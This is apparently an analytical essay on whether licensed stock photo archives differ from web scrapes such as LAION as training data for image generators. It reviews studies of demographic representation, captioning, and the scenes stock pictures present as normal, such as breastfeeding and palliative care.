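Generic pictures can be out of date. Simatzkin Ohana (2022) found that stock selfies still often showed the peace sign and the "duck face" after both had almost disappeared from ordinary users' selfies on Instagram. Simatzkin Ohana attributes this to stock selfies being meant to represent selfies in general, not to imitate current ones. The distinction may not matter for a model, which would learn the poses either way.

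To test how far this system could accommodate difference, Aiello and Woodhouse examined Genderblend, a set of 374 Getty images promoted from 2014 as a more inclusive view of gender. They describe a tension between customers' demand for pictures that look authentic and the need to keep pictures flexible. The set included a wider range of people but showed them in different kinds of scene. Women doing traditionally male jobs and fathers caring for children mostly appeared in busy, realistic surroundings. Queer and transgender people mostly appeared outside work and family life, in studio shots or close-cropped portraits that emphasised their bodies. The study is a close reading of one small set and doesn't count how often coded features appear, so it can't show how common the pattern was across Getty's archive.

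Frosh returned to whether the genre deserves its reputation in *Is commercial photography a public evil?* (2020), subtitled "Beyond the critique of stock photography". Disegno quotes Frosh calling stock pictures "the wallpaper of consumer culture" in that paper. The description is unflattering, but people also live with wallpaper and make it their own. Kennedy et al. (2025), in *Generic visuals in the news as public images*, take a more favourable view, arguing that people connect generic pictures in the news with their own lives and use that experience to make sense of public issues.

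This is a reasonable defence of stock photography for human audiences. It is less reassuring about training, because a model has only the pixels, the caption and the frequency of similar pairs, with no life experience to compare them with.

### The web scrape is selected too

Scraped images are far from a random sample of the world, even though scraping requires no casting budget or model releases. A crawler can collect only pictures that someone has put online, usually with some text. Automated filters then discard much of what it finds.

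The most closely studied scrapes come from LAION, a non-profit that took image links and alt text from Common Crawl. Its largest dataset, LAION-5B, contained 5.86 billion pairs of pictures and text. LAION used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, to discard pairs that scored too low. It also published subsets for particular uses. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited one of these subsets, which had about 1.2 billion pictures with English captions and which Stability AI used to train the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. The subset included only pictures that received a high enough score from a model that predicts how visually appealing people will find a picture.

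Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of images that scored above and below a stricter cut-off that researchers often use. Images with captions mentioning women were more likely than chance to score above it, while those with captions mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were more likely to score below it. The predictor had been trained mostly on the preferences of English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. When Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, no African, Egyptian or Islamic work reached the cut-off. This may be partly because the predictor scores flat pictures higher than photographs of objects. The caption results also need to be interpreted carefully, because people often leave out what they consider ordinary. For example, Taylor and colleagues point out that captions rarely mention that someone is white.

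The audit also found that stock agencies, including Getty, were among the sites that supplied the most pictures. A developer that replaces a scrape with a stock archive therefore partly keeps what it already had, which reduces the difference that premise 1 depends on.

The clearest difference is in hateful and sexual material, although most of the evidence is now historical. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) recounts that LAION withdrew LAION-5B in 2023 and released a cleaned version in 2024. Researchers had found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in the original dataset, and earlier audits had found pornography and degrading stereotypes in the smaller LAION-400M.

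*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) used a hate-speech detector on millions of captions. It flagged 0.298% of those sampled from LAION-400M and 0.344% of those from the English part of LAION-5B. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) still found hateful captions after removing images that LAION's own filter had marked as unsafe.

The first of these audits also compared two models of the same design, one trained on each dataset. Each model assigned one of eight labels to each of 597 studio portraits, and every label except "human being" was offensive. The model trained on the smaller dataset labelled 14% of the Black men "criminal", and the model trained on the larger one labelled 77.4%. The rise in hateful captions seems too small to explain this increase, and the datasets differed in many other ways. Still, the result shows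 that two scrapes from the same source can produce very different models, so "the web" is not a single reference distribution.

An agency's moderation and commercial interests should keep out nearly all material of this kind, so premise 1 seems to hold here even without an independent audit of the archives. The effect on milder associations is harder to predict. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label almost 200 million people detected in that dataset. Men, and people the classifiers perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared disproportionately with crime-related content. An archive without news photographs contains few pictures of real arrests, which might weaken that link, but staged pictures of burglars could introduce another.

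Girrbach and colleagues also found that simple counts of how often each gender appeared with particular words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models. This is good evidence that the mix of pictures and words matters, but it is a correlation within one scraped dataset, with no licensed archive for comparison.

### How captions can bring the web back

Even a fully licensed set of pictures can carry associations from the web if a web-trained model writes the captions. The best-documented case is CommonCanvas, a family of image generators trained on Flickr photographs. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes how the CommonCanvas developers collected about 70 million pictures under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse the work. Fewer than a third had any accompanying text, and often that was only a title or a web address, so the developers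 had BLIP-2, a model trained on the web-scraped dataset LAION-400M, write a caption for every picture. They call the method "telephoning", after the party game in which a message changes as players pass it on. BLIP-2 describes a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", and the generator learns from that description without seeing the name.

The loss of detail is useful for copyright, but a captioner also labels what is in each picture. Suppose a licensed archive contains 100 pictures of male doctors and 100 of female doctors. The captioner labels 90 of the men and 60 of the women "doctor" and the rest "nurse". Women then make up 40% of the pictures captioned "doctor", although the archive was evenly split. Captioning has acted as another filter, and the captioner learned from the web how often to label men and women as doctors.

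These figures are invented, and no one has measured the effect in CommonCanvas. The existing evidence concerns famous characters. When users hinted at them without naming them, CommonCanvas could still produce close likenesses of Elsa from *Frozen* and of Harry Potter, though less readily than Stable Diffusion 2. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) also got famous film characters from a larger version of CommonCanvas in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. The captions may have passed on some of these likenesses. But the text encoder had also learned from LAION captions, and Flickr users photograph plenty of costumes and toys, so neither result shows which source was responsible. *TextTeacher* (2026), which studies how captions can help train vision models, warns that biases passed on this way may be hard to detect.

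CommonCanvas is also an imperfect stand-in for a stock archive. Its photographs were about a decade old, and no agency had selected them for sale. It does worse than Stable Diffusion 2 on faces, which would complicate any count of who appears in its output. But machine-written captions could matter more in Getty's generator. Getty reports up to 120 billion tokens of text, which it describes only as "image data enrichment". If all of it is captions, that is about 250 tokens per picture, enough to describe a person's mood, role and surroundings as well as name the subject.

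CommonCanvas came close to separating the effect of captions from the effect of pictures. It trained two models on the same 90 million LAION images, one with the original web text and the other with BLIP-2's captions. The new captions made little difference to image quality on one standard test and lowered it noticeably on another, so captions alone can change a model. However, CommonCanvas did not count the men and women in the two models' pictures.

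## Who appears in stock collections

Few researchers have counted the people in a whole stock archive. Most search an agency's site for a few terms, keep the first results and do a content analysis, in which trained coders record a fixed set of features for each picture and tally them.

### Two search samples and one bulk download

Chichester, Jewell and colleagues (2022), in *The cost of diversity*, searched five image libraries in November 2021: Adobe Stock, Canva, Getty Images, Pixabay and the library in Microsoft Office. They had earlier struggled to find a stock picture of a pregnant Latina woman, according to NC State's *Study Underscores Lack of Diversity in Stock Photography Sites*. They searched each library for five health topics (healthy eating, exercise, quitting smoking, vaccination and pregnancy) and took the first 25 results for each topic, yielding 495 relevant pictures. They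 recorded the gender, age and ethnicity a reasonable viewer would assume each person to be, and matched skin colour to a ten-step chart, whose steps they merged into three bands. Two coders revised the definitions until they agreed well on every feature, and one coder then coded all the pictures.

Redondo-Arolas, Codina and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Stock Photography, and Image Banks*, compared 300 photographs from Shutterstock and Getty with 300 AI-generated pictures from Adobe Stock and Lexica, a library of Stable Diffusion output. They searched each source for a photograph of a smiling person in a landscape, in the city and on the beach, and collected the first 50 results from each search. In a companion chapter on the method, Freixa, Redondo-Arolas and colleagues (2025), in *IA y bancos de imágenes*, explain that a neutral request should produce a balanced mix of people if the source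 is unbiased. This is a demanding standard for ethnicity, because an equal split across the coding scheme's six ethnic categories would give each a sixth of the pictures, whatever its share of any real population.

The artist Michael Mandiberg (2024), in *Taking Stock, Heft Gallery, New York*, describes code that downloaded every picture of an individual person, with its keywords, from every stock site available. The code collected 130,184,028 pictures, and 75 million remained after it removed groups and close-ups of body parts. The exhibition text gives few figures and no error rates, but its totals don't depend on how a search engine ranks pictures because Mandiberg didn't use search results.

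### Skin colour and ethnicity

The health pictures look much less diverse by skin colour than by ethnicity. Of the 196 pictures in which Chichester and colleagues could classify ethnicity, 51.5% included someone from a racial or ethnic minority. A group picture counts if even one person in it belongs to a minority, so if 20% of all models did and photographers combined them at random, 49% of pictures of three people would count. Of 249 pictures of one person, 77.5% showed skin in the lightest band and 3.6%, or nine pictures, showed skin in the darkest.

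In the searches for healthy eating and quitting smoking, none of the pictures of only one person showed someone with dark skin. Seven of the 42 group pictures about healthy eating included someone in the darkest skin-tone band. NC State's press release omits this distinction and says that the searches returned nobody with dark skin.

Redondo-Arolas and colleagues found mostly white, European-looking people in all four sources, with slightly more Black people in the AI-generated pictures. Both studies searched Getty, which was the most diverse library in the health searches. Their results may differ because they searched for different things. A customer looking for a vaccination picture often wants to reach a particular community, while "a smiling person on the beach" suggests a holiday advertisement. The Spanish team also excluded group pictures, and these raised the count in the American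 study.

Mandiberg's data show where the photographers work, a possible cause that search samples can't reveal. Ukraine and Belarus have each produced more than twice as many of the pictures as the United States, and Russia and Serbia have each produced more than France, Germany and the United Kingdom combined. The exact order is uncertain, because CSI Today's *Michael Mandiberg's Taking Stock Seeks Deeper Insight into Stock Images* (2025) quotes Mandiberg as naming Ukraine and Russia as the two largest sources, and The Brooklyn Rail's *Taking Stock of Generative “AI”* (2024) gives the same two. In all three accounts, a few mostly white countries in Eastern Europe supply a large share of the pictures. Fewer than 10% of the pictures from these countries are tagged with any ethnicity other than white, although the share showing people of other ethnicities could be higher if some photographers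 leave ethnicity out of their keywords.

The Brooklyn Rail points out that the stock "girl next door" who appears to live in an American suburb may be a Ukrainian woman in Ukraine. A model trained on her picture would learn to associate American suburbs with the people available to photographers in Eastern Europe.

Fashion magazines show that commercial pictures can favour white models even where few readers are white. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) used automatic classifiers on *Vogue* covers from 21 international editions. White models appeared on 86% of the Japanese covers and 70% of the Thai ones. In the American edition, white models appeared on over 70% of covers in almost every year for decades, but from 2019 to 2023 Black models appeared on more than a quarter. An archive built up over decades would still include the older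 pictures.

### Paid libraries and free ones

Chichester and colleagues found that pictures in paywalled libraries were more likely to include minorities and darker skin, and less likely to include signs of wealth, than pictures in free libraries. They compared odds, meaning the number of pictures with a feature divided by the number without it. The odds that a picture included someone from a minority were 2.08 times as high in paywalled libraries as in free ones, and the odds of darker skin were 1.70 times as high. The odds of a sign of wealth, such as expensive French cookware in a kitchen, were only 0.38 times as high. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if commercial selection simply favoured white and wealthy people.

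| Library | Someone from a minority | Lightest skin band, one person | Sign of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images | 42 of 62 (68%) | 53 of 83 (64%) | 3 of 120 (3%) |
| Microsoft Office | 6 of 10 (60%) | 13 of 16 (81%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Canva | 21 of 43 (49%) | 46 of 55 (84%) | 14 of 117 (12%) |
| Adobe Stock | 28 of 66 (42%) | 52 of 63 (83%) | 19 of 117 (16%) |
| Pixabay | 4 of 15 (27%) | 29 of 32 (91%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |

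The contrast between paid and free libraries is weaker than it looks, because it depends on which libraries count as paid. The counts in the table reproduce the published ratios of 2.08 and 0.38 almost exactly if Getty and Canva count as paid and Adobe Stock as free. No other grouping comes close to both ratios. Adobe Stock sells most of its pictures, so it seems to belong with the paid libraries. Moving it there lowers the ratio for minorities from 2.08 to about 1.7, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.0, which is compatible with no difference. Signs of wealth would still be rarer in the paid libraries (10% of pictures against 18%), but this difference would also fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

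Comparing individual pictures by price also gives mixed results. Paid pictures were clearly less likely than free ones to show signs of wealth, but the differences in ethnicity and skin colour were small enough to be due to chance.

The difference between Getty and Adobe is better supported. The odds of a Getty image showing someone from a minority were 2.69 times those for Adobe, even after Chichester and colleagues adjusted for topic and whether a face was visible. Getty images were also much less likely to show signs of wealth. The cause can't be determined from the study, though Getty had by then spent years promoting more inclusive pictures. This suggests that, for AI training, the choice of archive could matter as much as the decision to license. A developer that licensed Adobe Stock in 2021 might have acquired pictures of a less diverse set of people than one that licensed Getty.

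### Gender

Women outnumber men in stock pictures, unlike in much other commercial imagery. Redondo-Arolas and colleagues found that women made up more than half of the people shown in the two photo banks, and that the AI-generated pictures were closer to an equal split. CSI Today reports that about two-thirds of Mandiberg's pictures show women, about 1.3 times their share of the population. That figure comes from the bulk download, so agencies' search rankings probably don't fully explain the excess of women.

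Chichester and colleagues report women in 89.5% of the health pictures and men in 37.6%, but one of the five searches was for pregnant women. Without that search, women appear in about 85% of the pictures and men in about 54%, based on the paper's counts. The figures add up to more than 100% because many pictures show both.

In film, by contrast, men appear more often than women. AlDahoul and colleagues examined the casts of 12,907 American films and found that women's share of roles peaked at 40.4% in 2019. Films and stock pictures are both selected commercially, so commercial selection alone doesn't predict which gender will appear more often. TriplePundit reports, without naming a source, that men take 90% of stock images. If that is roughly right, mostly male photographers are producing pictures mostly of women, so the photographer's gender doesn't predict the subject's gender either.

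The share also varies widely by subject. Mandiberg's code sorted the pictures into 64 topics by keyword and blended 64 typical pictures from a topic into a single portrait. According to CSI Today, the portrait for "business, corporate, executive" has short hair, traces of a moustache and a suit and tie, while the one for "fashion, beautiful, pose" has traces of lipstick and long hair. A model trained on this archive could therefore draw women more often when asked for "a person" and men more often when asked for "an executive".

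The coders judged no one in the health pictures to be non-binary. They relied on appearance and context, so their count doesn't measure how many non-binary people posed for the pictures.

### Age

Few of the health pictures showed children or older people. Of the 116 pictures that showed a single person whose age the coder could judge, 101 showed a young or middle-aged adult, 11 an older adult and four a child or teenager. The photo banks in Redondo-Arolas and colleagues' study also showed mostly adults, while the AI-generated pictures tended to show younger people.

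The largest counts of older people come from AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, and they cover published pictures rather than archives. AARP (2019) found over-50s in only 15% of 1,116 online images, although nearly half of American adults are over 50, which gives a representation ratio of about 0.3. According to AARP's announcement, the sample came from 2.7 million images on professional websites and on the social media accounts of brands and "thought leaders" with at least a million followers. AARP chose topics in which it expected older people to be over- or under-represented, so the 15% may not apply to online pictures in general.

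A follow-up used 1,034 images from 2023. AARP reports that 14% of the pictures showed over-50s at work, compared with 13% in 2018, and calls this unrealistically low because over-50s make up more than a third of the workforce. But these figures aren't directly comparable, because the 14% is a share of pictures of older people, many of whom have retired, while the workforce figure is a share of all workers. A better test would be to count over-50s among all pictures of people at work.

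The ages shown can also differ by gender. AlDahoul and colleagues found that male film actors were older than female ones on average, and that the gap grew from 3.9 years in the 1960s to 7 years in the 2000s. If stock photographers cast in the same way, an archive could contain many women but few older women. The content analyses of stock pictures report gender and age separately, so they can't show whether this happens.

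### Disability

Redondo-Arolas and colleagues found no one with a disability in any of the 600 pictures, but a small sample can miss a group that makes up a low share of a collection. Freixa and colleagues explain that the usable sample was smaller than 600 because the searches also returned couples, groups and empty scenery. Only 44.84% of the results from the photo banks fitted the request, compared with 60.36% from the AI sources. If that left about 135 usable photographs from the photo banks, there would be a one-in-20 chance of finding no disabled people even if 2.2% of such photographs showed one.

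TriplePundit reports that 2% of stock photos represent disability, while 15% of people have a disability. It doesn't explain how either figure was measured, though the 2% is consistent with what the Spanish team found. The comparison also exaggerates the gap, because many disabilities don't show in a photograph. Coders would classify some disabled models as non-disabled, while the 15% presumably includes people with invisible disabilities.

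AARP's figures for mobility aids avoid this problem, because walking frames and wheelchairs are usually visible. In 2023, 1% of the pictures of over-50s included a mobility aid, although 12% of over-50s regularly use one. The representation ratio is about 0.08, the lowest of any group here. However, people who use a walking stick on the stairs may not have it with them in every photograph.

### Occupation

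Pictures of workers allow a more exact comparison than pictures of "a person", because governments publish statistics on who does each job. In a master's thesis at the University of Illinois, *Investigating representational biases in stock photo website search results*, Song (2021) compared Shutterstock's pictures of various occupations with American labour statistics and with an equal split of genders and races. The pictures differed from both, and the size of the difference varied by occupation. Whether a job was common in cities or in rural areas had no consistent effect on the bias.

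Song also noticed that photographers make pictures more widely usable by showing only hands and arms, or silhouettes, and that contributors offer illustrations instead of photographs. These techniques help only partly, because viewers can often still guess the person's gender or race. Half of the pictures in the health searches had no visible face, as did 80% of those for vaccination. Coders often can't classify the ethnicity of people in such pictures and leave them out of the count, but a model trained on the pictures still learns from visible skin colour, such as that of an arm receiving an injection.

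Singh, Chayko and colleagues came closest to comparing a stock archive with the open web in *Female librarians and male computer programmers* (2020). According to Hyperallergic's *Online Images Reinforce Gender Biases Around Professions, Study Says*, they searched for librarians, nurses, computer programmers and civil engineers on Shutterstock, Wikimedia, Twitter and the *New York Times* website. Compared with the workforce, women were over-represented as librarians and nurses and under-represented as programmers and engineers. In a Rutgers University summary, Schumann reports that the pattern was most pronounced where algorithms selected most of the images, as on Twitter. Images from Shutterstock and the newspaper were more likely to challenge the stereotypes. The newspaper's results, for example, included more female engineers and male nurses than labour statistics would predict.

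Singh and colleagues see this as an argument for human curation. That reading is reasonable, but the study covers only four jobs, and the platforms also differ in their users, purposes and search engines. For example, a newspaper may publish a picture of a female engineer because the story is about her gender.

### Comparing the archives with the open web

The larger studies of the open web use Google Images. Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson (2015) compared the first 100 results for each of 45 occupations with the American workforce. According to figures from the University of Washington, women made up 11% of the chief executives pictured but 27% of real ones, and 25% of the authors pictured but 56% of real ones. Women were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 64% in pictures and 50% in the job. The two percentages were within five points of each other for nearly half of the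 occupations.

Later research by Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) found a more consistent skew in nearly 350,000 Google images of people in jobs and social roles. Stanford reports that, relative to the workforce, the images over-represented men across the board, whereas written descriptions more often over-represented women. But a Pew Research Center study found that search results could look more mixed than real workplaces. According to HR Dive, one gender held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the jobs Pew studied, while only 21% of the image searches were that lopsided. A search engine could produce this result while under-representing women overall if it showed too many men in jobs that women dominate.

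Counts of who appears in pictures also don't measure how those people are portrayed. In Kay and colleagues' study, many of the top pictures of female construction workers showed models in skimpy costumes and hard hats. A coder recording only gender and occupation would count each model as a woman in construction.

The evidence doesn't yet show that a developer would raise women's share of its training images by switching from a web scrape to a stock archive. Stock archives over-represent women and Google under-represents them, but the stock studies with the clearest excess of women looked at people in general, while the Google studies looked mostly at jobs. The Google searches also came from different years, and their results include stock pictures because Google indexes the agencies' own pages.

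No published study appears to have applied one coding scheme to both a licensed archive and a web scrape of the kind that developers train on. There is also no comparable count for the photo archives of news agencies such as the Associated Press or Reuters, which developers have also licensed. The argument's first premise, that licensed archives differ from the scrapes they replace, is therefore plausible but unmeasured for demographics. Researchers could test it with the classifiers that Girrbach and colleagues ran on LAION-400M, if an agency gave them access to its archive.

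### Why top search results are a poor sample of training data

The first page of search results can show a quite different mix of people from the full archive. Suppose an agency has 10,000 pictures of nurses, of which 1,000 show men, and its search engine puts 25 of those 1,000 among the first 50 results. A researcher who did a content analysis of the first page would conclude that half of the nurses are men, but a model trained on the archive would learn from a set in which 10% are. The error could also run in the opposite direction, if male nurses were common in the archive but absent from the first page.

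Agencies have reasons to rank pictures in ways that produce such gaps. Barnett reported that past downloads influence the order. An agency may also promote newer or more inclusive pictures. Guilbeault describes a similar gap on the web. According to Stanford, plenty of pictures of both women and men exist for every occupation in the 2024 study, but Google's algorithm appears to favour those of men.

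The wording of a search can also change which pictures it returns. When Freixa and colleagues included the word "photography" in their request, Shutterstock returned several pictures of people taking photographs, which hardly appeared when the word was left out. The same change made almost no difference on Getty. It didn't affect the results for gender, age or ethnicity on any platform, but the team tested the word on only one request, for a smiling person in the city. *Perceptions in Pixels* criticizes image-search studies more broadly for relying on hand-picked queries from narrow categories, such as occupations. Researchers tend to pick queries where they expect bias, so their results may not describe the archive's other pictures.

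Removing near-duplicates from a study's sample can widen the gap further. Photo banks often return five or six nearly identical versions of one shot, and Freixa and colleagues removed the repeats so that no single scene would dominate. Developers may also remove duplicates, but slightly different framings can survive that step. If photographers upload more versions of each shot for some groups than for others, a count of distinct scenes won't match how often each group appears in the training data.

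Surveys of buyers have the same limitation, because they show what buyers could find, which depends on search ranking and keywords as well as on what the archive contains. *Perceived Availability of Culturally and Demographically Diverse Photographs for Health Education Materials* (Buller, Bettinghaus and colleagues, 2015) reports that health educators in Colorado were dissatisfied with the diversity of commercial stock sites. *Representation of skin tone* reports that genetic counsellors named the lack of diversity in stock photography as their most common obstacle to using diverse pictures.

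Search samples are still good evidence about the pictures that designers buy and the public sees. For training data, they are most useful when a bulk count agrees with them, as Mandiberg's does on the excess of women. The sources are harder to reconcile on ethnicity. Half of the health pictures included someone from a minority, while fewer than 10% of the pictures from the largest producing countries have a non-white tag. Different definitions explain part of this gap, but agencies' first pages of search results may also be more diverse than their archives.

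### Collections that agencies add to correct the mix

Agencies have responded to criticism mainly by commissioning and promoting new pictures. Getty's Lean In Collection was an early example. In 2018 Getty launched the Disability Collection, which shows disabled people in everyday life, with the media company Oath (later Verizon Media) and the National Disability Leadership Alliance. Getty also lists Disrupt Aging, a collaboration with AARP with thousands of pictures of older people, and the Nosotros Collection, which shows Latino and Hispanic communities. Project ShowUs, a partnership with the soap brand Dove, began with more than 5,000 photographs by 116 women and non-binary photographers in 39 countries, according to TriplePundit.

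Such collections can greatly change what a search returns without noticeably changing the archive as a whole. Twenty-five highly ranked pictures of disabled office workers would fill the entire sample that Chichester and colleagues took for one search in one library. But if 2% of a training set the size of Getty's (479 million images) showed disabled people, raising the share to 3% would take about 4.9 million more pictures of disabled people.

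A small collection can improve how a model handles specific requests, even if it barely changes what the model draws by default. Suppose an archive has 2 million office pictures, 400 of which include a wheelchair user, and a new collection adds another 400. The share of pictures with a wheelchair user rises from 0.02% to 0.04%, so a model trained on them would still almost never draw a wheelchair user when asked for "an office worker". But it would have twice as many examples to learn from, so it might do better when a user asks for an office worker in a wheelchair.

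Some of the improvement may also disappear during training. People who posed for ShowUs could add their own search tags to the pictures, such as "confident" and "bosslady". If a developer replaces these tags with machine-written captions, the generator doesn't learn from the women's own descriptions of themselves.

Customers can also narrow a collection's effect. In the blog post *The changing face of women*, the consultancy Olson Zaltman looked at how publishers used Lean In pictures in 2017. Pictures of women in science were among the most downloaded, but they typically illustrated articles about women in science rather than articles about science. Pictures of non-white women tended to accompany stories about race and ethnicity, and the most common image in the collection was of a white woman in her twenties with long brown hair. The post doesn't state its method, so it is weak evidence.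 If the pattern is real, a crawler that copied those articles would collect the pictures with text about gender or race, and a model trained on these image-text pairs could learn that a female scientist is a special case.

AARP's two samples offer some evidence that published pictures can change within a few years. The share of over-50s shown with a phone, computer or other device rose from 4% in 2018 to 33% in 2023, and the share shown in active pursuits rose from 15% to 26%. Part of the change could reflect different publishers, because the minimum following for sampled accounts rose from one million to two million. AARP also doesn't show that Disrupt Aging caused the change, and older people's use of technology grew in those years.

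## Which ways of living stock pictures show as normal

Besides who appears in an archive, its pictures show what those people are doing, where they are, who is with them and how they seem to feel. Someone who has only seen pictures of mothers feeding babies at home, for example, may assume that mothers don't do it in cafés. Researchers have examined these features for a few subjects, including breastfeeding, dying, teenagers' use of phones and babies' sleep. Some counted how often the features appeared, while others mainly interpreted the pictures.

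### Breastfeeding on Adobe Stock

The most detailed count comes from Dinour and Shefchik, who studied breastfeeding pictures on Adobe Stock, a source of Firefly's training data. In June 2022 they searched for "breastfeeding" and "lactation", kept only standard-price photographs with people in them, and took the most relevant 2% of the 114,203 results. After removing irrelevant and withdrawn pictures, they coded the remaining 2,231 for 60 variables, from skin colour and facial expression to the presence of a breast pump.

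The typical picture shows a light-skinned parent and one baby against a plain background. Of the parents whose skin the coders could classify, 96% had light skin, and 95% of the pictures showed nobody except the parent and child. Only 41 included someone who looked like a partner, and one of those partners was the same sex as the parent. The setting was a photo studio or nondescript space in 58% of the pictures and a home in 30%.

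Dinour and Shefchik's figure of 12% for pictures showing public settings holds only if outdoor scenes, hospitals and vehicles are included. By their own counts, the restaurants, offices, malls and pools they give as examples appear in only 24 pictures, about 1%. Their description of the usual setting as private is an interpretation, since most of the pictures have no recognisable setting.

Only 4% of the pictures show the parent doing anything else: 24 parents look at a phone, 23 work, 12 drink something, five eat, and none watches television. This is odd, because the task can take up hours of the day. Of the 1,361 parents whose faces are visible, 60% smile and 37% have a neutral expression, while 40 look tired, frown or grimace. Ten babies are crying or distressed. Four pictures show a parent with a tattoo, and eight show a parent wearing glasses.

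The pictures also differ by the parent's skin colour. Dinour and Shefchik compared 2,072 light-skinned parents with 95 parents who had medium or dark skin, combining the last two groups because they were so small. Where hands were visible, a wedding ring appeared in 64% of the pictures of light-skinned parents and 23% of those of darker-skinned parents. Darker-skinned parents were more often shown outdoors (15% vs 7%) and with a nipple or areola visible (51% vs 39%), but less often with other breast skin visible (70% vs 82%). The two groups smiled equally often.

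The striking difference in rings rests on five rings in 22 pictures. If those pictures were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 43%, and chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. But several of them may come from one shoot, and nobody knows how many different parents they show. The differences in setting and exposed skin are even less certain, because Dinour and Shefchik made about 30 comparisons, enough for one or two to look significant by chance. Their suggestion that the extra exposure may clash with African American mothers' concerns about modesty is speculative, since a skin tone on an international site doesn't show that someone is African American.

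Two of three trained students coded each picture, and the third helped to settle disagreements. The two coders agreed more than 90% of the time on 51 of the 60 variables, but only 60% of the time on the parent's skin colour. Most of the skin-colour disagreements were minor. They were usually a single step on an 11-step palette, and 93% were among the three lightest steps, all of which count as light skin. High agreement on rare features is weaker evidence of careful coding, because two coders who marked "no tattoo" for every picture would agree perfectly.

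### Dying without distress

Metzger and Braun (2023), in *Imaginaries of Dying*, studied 618 stock photographs tagged "palliative care", which is care that aims to relieve suffering in serious illness. The photographs came from Getty Images, Shutterstock, iStock and Adobe Stock, and excluded illustrations and editorial images. The researchers used visual grounded theory, which develops categories from the pictures instead of starting with a fixed list. They sorted printed thumbnails by theme until they had four recurring types.

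By far the most common picture was a close-up of one person holding another's hand, with no faces shown. A cannula, a stethoscope or the edge of a bed frame suggests illness. Metzger and Braun call this type "presence" and read it as a promise that nobody has to die alone. In the second type, "composure", a smiling patient accepts a cup of tea or a blanket, often in a garden or a spotless home. "Empathy" shows young, slim, mostly female carers with an arm around an elderly patient who looks fairly fit. In "transcendence", a patient lies with closed eyes or gazes out of a window while light falls from above. Metzger and Braun argue that light suits a global market better than a crucifix because it evokes the sacred without tying the picture to one religion.

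Metzger and Braun then compared these scenes with published accounts by dying people, and found that the pictures left out much of what those accounts describe, including fear, uncertainty, loneliness and the failing body. They also left out grief, despair and most of the medical equipment. Metzger and Braun interpret the pictures as a version of the "good death" promoted by the modern hospice movement, and worry that families will expect something care can't deliver. Palliative nurses they spoke to disliked the pictures for similar reasons. But Metzger and Braun acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how patients and relatives see the pictures.

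The study gives no counts for the four types, which overlap, so readers can't tell whether a distressed patient appears in none of the 618 pictures or in a dozen. Metzger and Braun also deliberately left out search terms such as "dying" and "end of life", which might have returned bleaker pictures. Some of the serenity may be accurate, since the goal of palliative care is a calm, comfortable patient.

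### Phones, laboratories and success at work

*Visualizing teens and technology* (Thurlow, Aiello and Portmann, 2019) analyzed 600 stock pictures, made up of the 200 most popular results on teenagers and technology from each of Alamy, Getty Images and Shutterstock in October 2015. One person appeared alone in 44% of the pictures and two to five people appeared in 48%, but only 2% of all the pictures showed people really looking at each other. Only 11% showed a mix of ages, so parents and grandparents were scarce. Most of the pictures (82%) had little or only moderate background detail.

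Thurlow and colleagues conclude that the pictures "de-socialize" technology by making the device more important than the conversation it carries. That is a reasonable interpretation of the 2%, but not the only one, because two friends laughing at the same screen are also keeping each other company. Also, as the researchers partly concede, a photographer who has to fit a face and a phone into one frame will often show the person looking at the phone.

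The same three researchers also coded 600 pictures that these agencies returned for "social media". Of these, 47% contained no people, and about a quarter were network diagrams. Only one visible face had a clearly negative expression. These pictures also date from 2015, but in 2022 the team found similar and even identical pictures still in use in news stories.

| Subject and source | Positive expression | Negative expression |
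|---|---|---|
| Breastfeeding parents, Adobe Stock | 60% | 3% |
| Teenagers and technology, three agencies | 73% | 1.5% |
| Social media, three agencies | 70% | Under 1% |

The percentages cover only pictures in which coders could judge the expression, and the 3% for breastfeeding includes tired faces.

Pictures of medical work similarly concentrate on equipment. In *Glowing gels and pipettes aplenty*, Horton, Boyle and colleagues (2023) examined the top 50 results for "genetic test" from each of Getty Images and Adobe Stock. Staff appeared in 59 of the 100 pictures, often only as hands, and 39 pictures included a pipette or dropper. Seven showed someone having a test, and one hinted at a conversation about the results. The pictures included 19 microscopes, although most genetic tests hardly involve them. Horton and colleagues argue that the crisp, glowing images make testing look more certain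 than it is, although they admit that an inconclusive result is hard to photograph.

The evidence on office work comes from an agency's description of its own pictures. Getty Images' *Future of Work in Europe* says that pictures of success used to show growth in corporate-looking settings, but by 2022 had begun to include teamwork, contentment and get-togethers in surprising places. If this is right, the kind of working life an archive presents as good can change within five years, though both the older and newer pictures show people whose work is going well.

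### A common pattern and its exceptions

Stock pictures found with neutral search terms tend to show one or two people doing one thing in a nondescript place, looking content or blank. The evidence is strongest for the lack of negative feeling, which every study that recorded expressions found. It is weaker for solitude, because although pictures of phone use and breastfeeding mostly show no companions, palliative care pictures show hand-holding, and nearly half of the pictures of teenagers and technology contain more than one person.

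Stock pictures don't avoid everything that might offend. Metzger and Braun cite the art historian Wolfgang Ullrich, who says that stock photographs shouldn't violate taboos in their main markets, such as those on nudity or certain political gestures. Yet of the 2,231 breastfeeding pictures on Adobe Stock, 40% showed a nipple or areola and only eight included a nursing cover. The archive could therefore make breastfeeding seem less hidden than many mothers find it.

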